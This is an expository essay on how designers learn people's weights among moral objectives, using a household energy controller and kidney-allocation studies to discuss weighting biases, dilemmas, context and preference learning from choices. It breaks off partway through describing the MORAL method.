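# Learning how people weigh moral objectives in particular contexts, and when those preferences carry over to similar situations

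## What a moral trade-off is and why context matters

A moral trade-off is a choice in which doing better by one ethical objective means doing worse by another. People make such trade-offs all the time, mostly without stating a rule, and different people make them differently. When a machine acts on someone's behalf, its designers have to find out how that person would trade one objective against another, and whether an answer from one situation still holds in another.

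Suppose a program manages electricity for a household that has solar panels and a small battery and shares a local grid with its neighbours. At each step, the program decides how much power to draw from the local grid, how much to store or give back, and how much to buy from or sell to the national grid. Rémy Chaput simulated such a neighbourhood for a doctoral thesis and described it in *Chapter 3 Positioning, abstract overview and illustrative domain*. A household can move up to 2,500 watt-hours at a time, but its battery holds only 500. Three of Chaput's four moral rules count in favour of actions that improve the household's comfort, make comfort more equal across the neighbourhood, or avoid buying from or selling to the national grid. The fourth counts against actions that cost the household too much money. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024)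 calls these four values well-being, equity, environmental sustainability and affordability.

Chaput preferred this setting to the trolley problem, the thought experiment about diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Philosophers used that case to probe the difference between killing and letting die, and it is a poor model of the decisions a machine will face. During most hours on an energy grid, power is plentiful, so the controller can keep the house warm and leave enough for everyone else. On a winter evening with a drained battery, it may not be able to do both.

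### Objectives, weights and the single score

Each of the four values is an *objective*, something an option can do better or worse at. Suppose the controller scores every option from 0 to 1 on each objective, and take just two of them, well-being and equity, in that order. Drawing all the power the family wants might score (1, 0), because it leaves the neighbours with too little. Drawing almost nothing might score (0, 1), and drawing a moderate amount might score (0.5, 0.5).

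A *weight* is a number saying how much one objective counts against the others. *Scalarisation* turns an option's scores into one number, usually by multiplying each score by its weight and adding up the results:

overall score = (weight on well-being × well-being score) + (weight on equity × equity score)

With both weights at 0.5, the formula takes a plain average, and all three options score 0.5. A controller given only this number has no basis for choosing between them, but one option leaves the neighbours cold, another leaves the family cold, and the third spreads the discomfort. Chaput uses these scores in *Chapter 6 Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences* to argue that aggregation hides the conflict before anyone can decide how to resolve it.

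Changing the formula just creates other ties. Weights of 0.6 on well-being and 0.4 on equity break the original tie, but they give (1, 0) the same score as (0.6, 0.6). If the controller instead ranks options by their lower score, (0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) tie.

A tie would be harmless if the family were indifferent between the options, but usually nobody has asked them. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes the common practice, in which an engineer guesses at a combined score, watches what the machine does, and adjusts the score until the behaviour looks acceptable. The engineer has then settled the trade-off for people who may never learn that there was one. A single score also makes mistakes hard to diagnose. If a robot smashes a vase, its owner might find in its records that swerving would have lowered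 the score by 3.451, but could learn very little from that. With separate scores, the owner could see that swerving would have saved the vase and raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point, and could then dispute either the estimate or the priority.

Much of the technical work on this problem is in *multi-objective reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and gradually learns to favour the actions that bring the largest total reward. The multi-objective version replaces the single reward with a list of numbers, one per objective, so the program can learn a range of behaviours and a person can choose among them later.

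### From trade-off to dilemma

Some options can be compared without weights. If one option scores at least as well as another on every objective, and better on at least one, it *dominates* the other, and nobody who cares about those objectives has a reason to choose the worse one. The *Pareto front* is the set of options that no other option dominates. If we add a wasteful plan that scores (0.5, 0.3) to the three energy plans, the moderate plan at (0.5, 0.5) dominates it, so only the original three are on the front.

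The front can contain options that a weighted sum will never select. Suppose the moderate plan scored only (0.4, 0.4) and the two extreme plans were unchanged. No other plan would dominate it, but for any weights that add up to 1, its weighted score would be 0.4 and the better extreme plan would score at least 0.5. A family might still choose the moderate plan because it can't accept anyone going cold. No pair of weights expresses that preference, but judging each plan by its lowest score would capture it. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon make the same point in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning* with a self-driving car that trades speed against comfort.

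A front can contain several options without posing a dilemma. By the strict definition, an option scoring (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9) does not dominate one scoring (0.900001, 0, 0, 0), though hardly anyone would hesitate to choose the first. Chaput initially tried counting every front with more than one option as a dilemma, but in early experiments this made every situation a dilemma. The thesis therefore adds *ethical thresholds*, the minimum satisfaction a user requires on each objective for an option to be acceptable. A *dilemma* is a situation in which no available option meets all the thresholds. If the family asks for 0.8 on well-being and 0.75 on equity, none of the original three plans passes, and somebody has to decide what to give up. If it asks for only 0.5 on each, the moderate plan passes and the controller can proceed. The same situation can therefore be a dilemma for one household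 and not for another.

Learning what the family would give up requires *elicitation*, meaning any procedure for learning a person's preferences by asking or observing. The controller could ask the family for a weight for each objective, show them two plans and ask which is better, or record how they set the thermostat. Deschamps and colleagues point out that most multi-objective algorithms skip this step. These algorithms either assume the user already has a formula for combining the objectives, or offer a set of behaviours and leave the user to pick, which gets hard when there are too many objectives to draw the front on a chart.

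A controller that consults the family at every step saves them no work, so its designers want one answer to cover many situations. This is the purpose of a *context*, a set of situations treated as alike when settling a trade-off. In Chaput's example, the same answer about consumption can apply at 2:00 and 2:01 in the morning, but the same options with the same conflict may call for a different answer at 7:00.

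### Two ways in which context changes a choice

If the answer differs at 7:00, either the facts or the family's priorities have changed, and each calls for a different remedy. For example, the family could buy power to heat the house or let it cool. The scores for each plan are invented and list well-being first, then affordability.

| Night | Weights | Buy power and heat | Let the house cool |
|---|---|---|---|
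| Mild | 0.5, 0.5 | (0.9, 0.4), total 0.65 | (0.7, 0.9), total 0.80 |
| Cold | 0.5, 0.5 | (0.9, 0.3), total 0.60 | (0.1, 0.9), total 0.50 |
| Mild, child ill | 0.8, 0.2 | (0.9, 0.4), total 0.80 | (0.7, 0.9), total 0.74 |

On an ordinary mild night, the family lets the house cool. On the cold night, it heats the house because leaving it unheated would be miserable, even though the family's weights haven't changed. It also heats the house on the mild night with a sick child. The plans score the same as on the ordinary night, but the parents now put less weight on the bill.

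The two switches look identical from the outside, but they have different consequences for what a controller should store. A controller that stores only "let the house cool" makes the wrong choice on both nights. One that stores the weights makes the right choice on the cold night without asking anyone, provided its scores are accurate, but still makes the wrong choice for the family with the sick child. Hayes and colleagues make the same distinction between a change in how the environment behaves and a change in preferences while the environment stays the same. Their example of changed preferences is a traveller who balances time, cost and comfort differently than usual before an important meeting.

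Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, observe that earlier work often treats context as something that changes how the environment and its rewards work. In their system, context also sets the order of priority among objectives. Their car puts pedestrian safety first in busy urban areas, travel time first on a highway, and avoiding uneven surfaces first in a construction zone. The ordering is strict, so a lower objective only decides between options that tie on all the higher ones.

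The highway case may not need a new ordering. Highways typically have no pedestrians, as the paper notes, so a car that always put pedestrian safety first would still choose the fast option. Chaput's thesis has a similarly ambiguous example, suggesting that people may rank the values differently in summer and in winter, depending on their resistance to heat or cold, the climate, and the cost of heating or cooling. But a change in the price of heating is a change in the facts, and fixed weights could already account for it.

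Perhaps the weights of the sick child's parents did not change, and a cool bedroom is just worse for a child with a fever. If the cooling plan's well-being score falls from 0.7 to 0.3 and both weights stay at 0.5, heating wins by 0.65 to 0.60. One observed decision can't distinguish this explanation from a change in weights, but more choices can. If the parents care less about money this week, they should also be readier to pay extra for cleaner power, whereas if a cool room has only become more harmful, their choices between money and sustainability should stay the same. Any claim that someone's values "depend on context" therefore needs care when it is based on a single decision.

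Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, give another reason for changing the weights. They assign weights to whole ethical theories, such as utilitarianism, which judges actions by the well-being they produce, and deontology, which judges them by rules. Researchers typically elicit such weights with generic scenarios that omit most of the detail. Szabo and Modgil imagine a firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient or, in another room, a stock of insulin that dozens of patients may need if the blockade lasts. The robot has little time and little computing power, so its forecast about the blockade may well be wrong, whereas the rule to help a person in immediate danger doesn't depend on a forecast. They conclude that the rule should take precedence even if most people favour utilitarianism, and they discount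 the utilitarian evaluation of the insulin room with a reliability factor of 0.1.

The doubt in that story is about a prediction, and nobody's values change. A designer could account for the doubt in the scores instead of the weights, by discounting the benefit of the insulin for the chance that the blockade ends soon. Either way, the example is a reason not to take weights from a simplified scenario and apply them unadjusted. But the example is invented, so it doesn't show how much real people's weights change.

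### Three kinds of reuse

*Reuse* means applying an earlier answer to a new situation without asking again. The risk depends on how much the new situation differs from the old one.

The easiest case for reusing a choice is when the same question comes up again later. On Monday at 2:00, with the battery nearly empty, the family chose warmth over cost, and on Thursday everything the controller can observe is the same. Reusing Monday's choice is a mistake if the family would now answer differently, perhaps because it was always close to indifferent or has since reconsidered. Chaput expects some users to revise a stored choice after learning something new. To assess this risk, researchers can measure *stability*, how often a person gives the same answer to the same question, by asking twice.

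Consistent answers to one dilemma don't show that a preference carries over to a new dilemma of the same kind. Suppose it is now 2:40, the battery is a quarter full, and the conflict is still between warmth and cost. The family could answer Monday's question the same way every time and still regard this as a different one. The available options also matter. Szabo and Modgil describe a simulation in which people judge that a self-driving car in a tunnel should swerve into the wall, probably killing its passenger, to avoid killing three pedestrians. A real tunnel might be wide enough for the car to slide along the wall, with some risk of injury to the passenger and of serious injury to one pedestrian. They argue that sacrificing the passenger is then no longer strictly required, because the original judgement depended on there being only two options. Repeating the original question would never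 reveal this. Testing whether a preference carries over means asking the same person about several dilemmas from the supposed group, including borderline ones, and checking whether one answer fits them all.

The hardest case is a different kind of dilemma, in which the controller has learned how the family trades warmth against cost and must now decide how much power to leave for a neighbour who is short of it. Chaput goes further and suggests that future research could build a system that learns preferences by watching a user's choices in situations unrelated to the energy application, but the thesis does not test this. It would need evidence of *transfer*, which means that preferences learned in one situation predict the person's choices in a different one. To show this, researchers have to make their prediction before the person chooses, then check that it is more accurate than a simple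 guess, such as what most people would do.

Machine-learning papers also use "transfer" for something else. LIRIS's *Thesis of Timon Deschamps*, a summary from a computer science laboratory in Lyon, says that one part of the thesis uses similarities between formulas for combining objectives, so that an agent can carry knowledge from one formula to another as its user's preferences change. An agent could do this very well without having learned what the family wants for its neighbour. A weight for warmth against cost contains no information about equity. Inferring one from the other requires a further assumption about the person, for instance that people who spend freely on their own comfort are also generous with others, which may be false.

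## Asking people for numerical weights

A family could tell a controller what numerical weights to give warmth and cost. Decision analysts, who advise governments and companies on choices with several objectives, have asked people for such weights since the 1970s, and most of what researchers know about the answers comes from that field.

### Rating, allocating and swinging

In *direct rating*, the person rates the importance of each objective, often from 0 to 100, and the analyst divides each rating by the total so that the weights add up to 1. If the family rates well-being at 100, equity at 60 and affordability at 40, the total is 200 and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In *point allocation*, the family divides 100 points among the objectives, so it can give one objective more points only by taking them from another. Both methods are quick, and the family can answer without looking at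 any plans.

That convenience comes with a problem, which Pöyhönen (1998) illustrates in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* with a job seeker who calls salary the most important goal, yet wouldn't take a job that pays ten Finnish marks more and is worse in every other way. These two views are consistent. In a weighted sum, the weight on salary describes how much it matters to go from the lowest salary on offer to the highest, which can't be inferred from a general statement about the importance of salary.

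*Swing weighting* puts the missing information into the question. It goes like this:

1. The analyst finds the worst and best level of each objective among the available plans. For one winter night, the bedroom could be at 15 or 20 degrees, the neighbours could get 60% or 100% of the power they need, and the bill could be 10 euros or nothing.
2. The family imagines a plan with the worst level of everything: a cold bedroom, neighbours short of power and a 10-euro bill.
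3. The family picks the one objective it would most like to move to its best level. That change, or swing, gets 100 points.
4. The family compares each of the other swings with the first. If fully supplying the neighbours matters 60% as much as warming the bedroom, it gets 60.
5. The analyst divides by the total, as in direct rating.

In the *trade-off method*, people give a quantity instead of an importance score. The family might state the highest bill they would accept for a warm bedroom, and the analyst works out the weights from that answer.

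### The range behind the number

The range matters because a pair of weights implies a price. Suppose the controller scores comfort from 0 to 1, and scores cost so that a free plan gets 1 and the most expensive plan gets 0. With equal weights, the formula is:

overall score = 0.5 × comfort + 0.5 × (1 − cost ÷ highest cost)

Going from the least to the most comfortable plan adds 0.5 to a plan's score. If costs run from 0 to 100 euros, spending 100 euros subtracts 0.5, so the controller will pay up to 100 euros for that improvement. If costs run from 0 to 1,000 euros, it will pay up to 1,000. The range can widen just because a supplier adds an expensive plan to the list, even if the family's preferences haven't changed. To keep the limit at 100 euros with the wider range, the family would have to cut its weight on comfort from 0.5 to about 0.09 and raise its weight on cost to about 0.91.

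The UK government warns its analysts against basing weights on general importance alone in *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024). A family buying a car may rightly consider safety very important, but should give it a low weight if all the cars on its list are about equally safe, because safety then barely helps to choose between them.

People make this adjustment poorly. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, Fischer (1995) asked people to weigh salary against holidays in a job offer. The salary range was always $25,000 to $35,000, but the holidays ran from 10 to 20 days in one version and from 5 to 25 in another. Doubling the range should roughly double the weight on holidays relative to salary. When people rated importance directly, that relative weight did not increase. Swing weighting and the trade-off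 method did better, but still fell short of full adjustment. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) gives Fischer's results on an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means full adjustment: 0.12 for direct rating, 0.62 for swing weighting and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-offs. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) reports results from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34.

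Even a correction of 0.62 can be too small. Monat gives the example of a car buyer who puts a weight of 0.7 on price and 0.1 each on fuel economy, performance and style. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the analyst stretches that $200 gap over a full scale from 0 to 10, the cheapest car wins, although it is no better than the others on anything else. A full correction, using a price range of $8,000, lowers the weight on price to about 0.18, and the most expensive car wins easily. A correction of 0.62 lowers the weight only to about 0.51, and the cheapest car still wins by 5.07 to 4.94.

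One explanation is that people who rate importance may be reporting a general attitude, such as "health matters more than money", rather than a trade-off between particular amounts of each. *Measuring value tradeoffs* (Baron, 2000) describes a survey about car safety devices that fits this explanation. On average, people would pay only 20% more for a device that cut the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than for one that cut it by 4 in 100,000. If they would pay $100 for the smaller reduction, they would pay $120 for the larger, so the price of each 1-in-100,000 reduction drops from $25 to $10. An analyst valuing a third device would have little reason to choose one price over the other.

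Monat proposes keeping people's importance weights and changing the scales. He asked 42 students and staff at an American university to name a terrible price and an excellent price for a family car, based on their own experience. The averages were about $31,000 and $18,000, a range so wide that a $200 difference barely affects a car's score. Using these scales with each person's importance weights put the second-best car above the worst one for all 42 people. With swing weights and scales based only on the cars on offer, the order was wrong for six people. Two thirds of the group also preferred giving plain importance weights to giving swing weights.

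This evidence is weaker than it looks because Monat picked cases with nearly identical prices and decided in advance which ranking was correct. In a similar test with electric guitars, where few people put much weight on price, the two methods did about equally well. Von Nitzsch and Weber had also found that weights based on an "intuitive range" were no better than others. Monat replies that von Nitzsch and Weber never asked people for their own extremes.

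Fixed scales do have an advantage for a controller that stores weights. If 0 and 1 on the cost scale always stand for the same two amounts of money, adding an expensive plan doesn't change how much the controller will spend for a given gain in comfort. If the controller rescales every night to fit that night's plans, last night's weights imply a different amount tonight.

Asking for quantities can bias the weights, even though it did best in Fischer's experiments. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) had 336 people weigh three features of an apartment. The analyst has to choose one feature as the reference for all the comparisons, and the weights differed significantly depending on whether that was the person's most or least important feature. Using both as references reduced the bias.

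The weights people state also depend on the size of the amounts involved. Baron asked 53 people, most of them students, how much extra they would pay to shorten a shopping trip from 90 minutes to 30. Their answers implied a typical value for an hour of travel of about $16 when they were buying a $90 CD player and about $29 when they were buying a $270 television. People seemed to judge the extra cost as a share of the purchase price. A family might therefore say it would pay more for warmth when its bill is large than when it is small, even if it cares about warmth equally in both cases.

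### How the list of objectives changes the weights

The way the designer divides up the objectives affects the weights people give them. Suppose the family gives comfort 100 points and cost 50, so comfort has a weight of 0.67. The designer then replaces comfort with two narrower objectives, a warm bedroom and hot water. If these cover exactly what comfort covered, their weights should still add up to 0.67. But a family that considers both very important might give them 100 and 80 points and leave cost at 50, which raises comfort's share to 0.78.

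This is called *splitting bias*. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, tested for it by presenting the same three objectives as three to six separate items. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, reviewed fifteen earlier studies of weighting, five of which focused on splitting. All the splitting experiments found that the weights changed.

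Pöyhönen's explanation is that people mostly use numbers to rank objectives. Someone who gives 100 to one objective and 80 to another may mean only that the first matters more. When the analyst treats those numbers as exact ratios and scales them to add up to 1, an objective divided into more parts gets extra weight. The same habit would explain why methods that should produce the same weights don't. When Pöyhönen compared five methods, the weights differed because people used only the numbers each method suggested. In one popular method, the Analytic Hierarchy Process, people compare objectives two at a time and say how many times more important one is, up to a maximum of nine. With ten objectives, the most important one can't get a weight above 0.5, however strongly the person feels, because the other nine each get at least a ninth as much.

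Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, propose a different explanation, that people start with equal weights for every objective and then adjust them too little. If that is right, an analyst can estimate how strongly people stick to equal weights and correct for it. Both explanations predict weights that are too close together, so it is hard to tell them apart from the final weights alone.

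Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, reasonably questioned the early evidence because researchers had averaged the weights of large groups and then drawn conclusions about individuals. An average can shift because a few people change their answers a lot while everyone else is consistent. This matters for a controller that serves one household. In *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, Pöyhönen and two colleagues looked at individual answers in a new experiment and found that people's weights did change with the structure of the list. They add that even the order of the objectives may change.

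Warning people doesn't reliably fix this. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, worked with local residents and university students on the real question of how to regulate the water level of a lake and river. According to Marttunen and colleagues, the bias remained after instruction. Pöyhönen, however, reports an experiment in which people who understood the method better showed less bias.

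Most of these participants were students with nothing at stake, so Marttunen and colleagues also examined 61 real environmental and energy decisions. They found that the structure of the list can substantially influence the weights there too. They did not find the general tendency towards equal weights that some laboratory work had suggested, which is some evidence against the idea that people start from equal weights and adjust them only slightly.

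Wording may also affect the weights people give to ethical objectives. Marttunen and colleagues cite some evidence that people give environmental and social objectives more weight than economic ones, particularly when nobody spells out the consequences, possibly because those objectives sound morally better. When a family rates "equity" and "saving money", its ratings may reflect which one seems more respectable to care about.

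### Small changes in a weight, large changes in behaviour

Even if the family overcomes these difficulties and gives weights that accurately express its view, the controller still has to turn them into a decision, and the decision doesn't change evenly as the weights change. Suppose the two extreme energy plans again score (1, 0) and (0, 1) on well-being and equity, and a balanced plan scores (0.45, 0.45). Like the (0.4, 0.4) plan earlier, the balanced plan never gets the highest weighted score, whatever the weights.

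The weights therefore only determine which of the two extreme plans the controller picks. It picks the first when the weight on well-being is above 0.5 and the second when it is below. A family that lowers this weight from 0.95 to 0.55, hoping to leave a little more for the neighbours, sees no change. But lowering it from 0.51 to 0.49 switches the controller from giving the neighbours nothing to giving them everything.

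The size of the steps depends on the plans available that night:

| Balanced plan | Weights on well-being for which it wins |
|---|---|
| (0.45, 0.45) | none |
| (0.6, 0.6) | between 0.4 and 0.6 |
| (0.9, 0.9) | between 0.1 and 0.9 |

A weight of 0.65 therefore produces a compromise on a night when the balanced plan is very good and an extreme choice on a night when that plan is only fairly good. The family might approve of both decisions, but it couldn't have predicted either from the weight alone. If it tests its weights on one night and likes the result, it has learned little about which plan those weights will produce on another.

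The link between weights and outcomes is even harder to follow in programs that learn over many steps. Hayes and colleagues give the example of an engineer who wants a power system to double its average output. Doubling the reward for output may not achieve this, because the reward changes which strategy the program learns, and the outcome may not change in proportion to the reward. Some algorithms work out the best strategy for every possible set of weights in advance, so that users can enter their own weights later. In *Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences*, Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin object that users may still struggle to get what they want, since they have to search for the weights that produce it. They also argue that ordinary people can't make sense of lists of weights. Their own program uses weights internally to search for promising actions,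 but shows the household the actions instead of asking for weights.

Because the steps are uneven, a rough weight is sometimes enough. If the family's weight on well-being is between 0.7 and 0.9, the controller can choose among the three plans above without a more precise figure. Errors in a weight matter only near a point where the decision flips. With a balanced plan at (0.6, 0.6), those points would be around 0.4 and 0.6, and a controller could calculate them before deciding whether to ask anyone.

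### People who refuse to give a number

All these methods assume that a person will exchange one objective for another at some rate. But when asked how much money would justify leaving an elderly neighbour without heating, some people answer that no amount would. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca named such commitments *protected values*, which a person refuses to trade off against other values, particularly money. The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses *taboo trade-off* for an exchange between something people hold sacred, such as a human life, and something ordinary, such as money. People may be offended that anyone would even consider such an exchange. He distinguishes this from a *tragic trade-off*, where both sides are sacred, as when someone must choose which of two patients receives an organ.

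No weighted sum can fully represent a refusal to trade one objective for another. Suppose the controller puts a weight of 0.99 on the neighbour's warmth and 0.01 on saving money. It will still accept a loss of 0.005 in warmth for a gain of 0.9 in savings, since 0.99 × 0.005 is about 0.005 and 0.01 × 0.9 is 0.009. A higher weight on warmth makes the acceptable loss smaller but never brings it to zero unless the weight on money is zero, and then the controller ignores money even when nothing else is at stake. A strict order of priority, like the one in Rustagi and colleagues' car, rules out the exchange.

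But most people probably don't mean strict priority, which would require the family to spend its last euro to warm the neighbour's bedroom by a hundredth of a degree. A designer can check by asking about small harms, such as whether the family would accept the neighbour's room being a tenth of a degree cooler for ten minutes. If the family accepts, its earlier refusal was about serious harm, and it is willing to trade within some range of smaller harms. If it still refuses, the designer has better reason to treat the value as absolute.

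Alternatively, the refusal may concern an action rather than a quantity. A person may think it is wrong to cut off a neighbour's power without thinking anyone has a duty to make the neighbour as warm as possible. A constraint expresses this better than a weight. The controller discards every plan that cuts the neighbour off, then weighs up the rest. The minimum levels in Chaput's ethical thresholds work similarly.

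The person may also find the two options impossible to compare, which is different from finding them equally good. If two plans were exactly equal, making one a euro cheaper should settle the choice. If the family is just as stuck after the discount, then neither plan was better and they weren't equal either. A weighted sum can't represent this, because it always ranks one plan above the other or gives them the same score.

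Or the family may refuse just because the question seems cold or because a machine is asking. The refusal is then almost no evidence of what the family would do if it had to choose.

So a designer shouldn't read a refusal as an infinite weight, or replace it with an average of other people's answers. The refusal is good evidence that the person doesn't want the controller to make this exchange unprompted, but not of what the controller should do when the exchange is unavoidable. If the family also refuses to let its own sick child get cold, and there isn't enough power for both homes, the controller can't honour both refusals.

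### What trained analysts can add

Decision analysts know about most of these problems, but they argue that nobody should expect good weights from a form that people fill in alone. In the procedure the UK government recommends, a trained facilitator brings the participants together, usually for at least half a day. The participants score the options, discuss their disagreements and give swing weights. The facilitator then shows them how much each objective contributed to the result and asks whether the overall ranking makes sense to them.

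The facilitator also changes the weights to see whether the ranking stays the same. In the government's illustration, one option scores 85 and another 78.5. When the weight on the most important criterion rises from 50% to 60%, with small cuts to two of the others, the second option leads by 83 to 82.5. The participants then know that their decision depends on whether that criterion gets 50% or 60% of the weight, and they can discuss that choice instead of trusting the first set of numbers.

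Analysts also check whether the answers are consistent with each other. If a family says that a warm bedroom matters twice as much as the neighbours' supply, and that the neighbours' supply matters three times as much as the bill, then the bedroom should matter six times as much as the bill. If the family instead says three times, the analyst points out the conflict and asks which answer it wants to change. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, who wrote a standard text on the subject, argued that this rarely forces people to go against their convictions, since they are usually unsure about some of their answers and happy to revise those. Baron reports some support from studies in which he and his colleagues asked people to compare health conditions. The participants had no serious objection to resolving their inconsistencies, and different ways of measuring their preferences gave more similar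 results afterwards.

This is a good defence of weights for a decision like where to build a power station, which is worth half a day of people's time. It is less helpful for a household controller. A family might sit through one such session, but it won't hold another whenever the options change, and Fischer's results suggest that the family won't adjust its weights properly without one. A less demanding alternative is to ask only for a ranking and calculate the weights from it. Danielson, in *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA*, surveys methods that generate plausible weights from such limited information. These methods spare people from stating their preferences more precisely than they know them, but Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen warn that weights derived from rank order alone can easily introduce their own biases.

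Consistent answers can also be wrong. *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* tested four methods on how consistent people's answers were and how closely their weights matched those of managers at the US Department of Energy. Swing weighting and direct ratios of importance did fairly well on consistency but poorly on agreement with the managers. Pricing out, in which people convert each objective into money, agreed best with the managers, although its weights differed most from those of the other methods.

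The managers' weights are a questionable standard for ethical preferences, since a family is entitled to disagree with an energy department. For a controller, it would be more relevant to compare the weights people state with the weights implied by their own judgements of whole options. Von Nitzsch and Weber made a similar comparison. They asked some direct questions about the ratios between weights, and also used a statistical technique called regression to estimate weights from a series of judgements. The regression weights adjusted better to changes in range than the directly stated ones, but still adjusted less than the theory requires.

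## Inferring weights from choices

People who can't put a number on how much fairness matters can usually say which of two plans is better. An analyst can collect a series of these choices and work out which weights best explain them. Each question shows the amounts at stake, which ratings of general importance leave out. But the analyst has to assume a formula for how people turn facts into choices, and the accuracy of the weights depends on that formula.

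Much of the research on moral choices asks participants to decide which of two patients should receive the only kidney available for transplant. Participants first read a short profile of each patient. The profiles list *features*, which are measurable facts such as how many years of life the patient would gain or how many dependents they have. Features correspond to the scores on each objective in the energy example.

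### From choices to weights

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, describe the standard procedure as a loop. The program picks two cases and asks only which one the person prefers, which is called a *pairwise comparison*. It then finds the weights that best fit all the answers so far and picks two more cases.

People don't always answer consistently, so the formula usually gives the probability of a choice instead of a definite prediction. A popular one is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

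probability of choosing A over B = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718, and each score is a weighted sum of the patient's features. The probability of choosing A depends only on the gap between the scores, because the formula equals 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). This gap is called the *log-odds* of choosing A.

Suppose someone's weights are 0.1 per year of life gained and 0.5 per dependent. Patient A would gain 10 more years than patient B but has one fewer dependent.

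log-odds = (0.1 × 10) − (0.5 × 1) = 0.5

probability of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.5) ≈ 0.62

The model gives patient A a 62% chance of being chosen. With a gap of zero the chance would be 50%, and with a gap of 2 it would be 88%.

The analyst works backwards from the choices to the weights. Suppose the person picks patient A. Weights of 0.1 and 0.5 gave that choice a probability of 62%, while weights of 0.05 and 0.8 would have given it a log-odds of −0.3, or a probability of 43%. The answer therefore favours the first pair of weights by about 1.5 to 1. One such answer is weak evidence, but the evidence accumulates over dozens of answers, and the analyst keeps the weights that make the whole set of choices most probable.

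The ratio between the fitted weights gives an exchange rate, which for this person is five years of life per dependent. The overall size of the weights shows how consistently the person applies that rate. If both weights double, a dependent is still worth five years, but the chance of choosing patient A rises from 62% to 73%. A large weight on dependents can therefore mean that someone cares a lot about dependents or just answers very consistently, and an analyst has to compare it with the other weights to tell which.

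The formula also assumes that equal differences always count equally. Gaining 20 years instead of 10 has the same effect as gaining 40 instead of 30, and a first dependent counts as much as a fourth.

### Choosing the next question

Fitting weights for many features can take a lot of questions. *Active learning* is meant to reduce the number by choosing each question based on the earlier answers. In one common version, the program keeps a probability distribution over possible weights. After each answer, it raises the probability of the weights that predicted the answer well and lowers that of the others. It then searches for the question likely to narrow the distribution most.

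Suppose the program has narrowed the possibilities to the two pairs of weights above and considers them equally likely. It could ask any of three questions:

| Patient A compared with patient B | Chance of choosing A with weights 0.1 and 0.5 | Chance of choosing A with weights 0.05 and 0.8 | Probability of the first pair of weights if the person chooses A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 more years, one more dependent | 82% | 79% | 51% |
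| 10 more years, one dependent fewer | 62% | 43% | 59% |
| 20 more years, two dependents fewer | 73% | 35% | 67% |

The top question is nearly useless because both pairs of weights predict the same answer. The program asks the bottom question because the two pairs' predictions differ most there. Picking questions at random would often waste the person's time on ones like the top question.

This works well if the person's preferences stay the same, the formula can represent them, and the answers aren't too noisy. Keswani and colleagues doubt that moral preferences meet these conditions, partly because many participants in a ten-session kidney study weighed the features differently from one session to the next. To test how much this matters, they simulated people whose preferences broke each condition in turn. Each simulated person answered between 5 and 50 questions about cases with 3 to 15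 features, and they checked how well the fitted weights predicted 1,000 further choices. They compared random questions with two kinds of active learning. One asks about the pair of cases that are hardest to separate using the current weights, and the other is a Bayesian method that chooses the question whose answer should be most informative, as in the table.

In one set of simulations, the simulated people changed their minds partway through. Some dropped every feature except the one they cared about most, some went from one feature to many, and some switched to entirely new weights. With five features and a change after 10 questions, the Bayesian method recovered quickly, overtaking random questioning within about 10 more questions when people narrowed to their top feature. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods often did no better than random questioning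 for the rest of the session, and sometimes did worse.

Outdated answers do more damage in active learning than they do with random questions. They distort the fitted weights in both cases, but in active learning they also lead the program to ask questions that suit the person's old preferences. A designer could discard the first few answers or give recent ones more influence, but this only helps if people's preferences become stable over time, and otherwise it wastes good answers.

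The effect of noise depended on its source. When the weights were fixed and people only made slips, mostly between options they valued about equally, the Bayesian method still beat random questions, even with a lot of noise. When the weights varied from one question to the next, active learning had almost no advantage. The energy controller has only four objectives, so it is close to the easier end of the range that Keswani and colleagues simulated. But if the family's weights shift with the time of day or a child's health, choosing questions carefully won't make up for those shifts.

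### Learning weights while learning to act

Choosing which patient gets a kidney is a single decision, but a controller makes a long series of decisions, and a person may only be able to judge the result of the whole series. Researchers therefore ask people to compare *trajectories*, which are records of everything a program did over some period. The program then has to learn both the person's weights and how to behave well under them, usually at the same time.

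An early example is the method that Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, developed for combining several social norms. The name stands for Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning. It works like this:

1. The program studies demonstrations of good behaviour, such as someone helping people in danger, and infers a scoring rule that rewards similar behaviour. If there are several demonstrators with different priorities, it infers one rule for each. A designer can add another rule by hand for the main task.
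2. It starts with a distribution over the possible weights on these rules, and trains itself to get a high score using the average weights.
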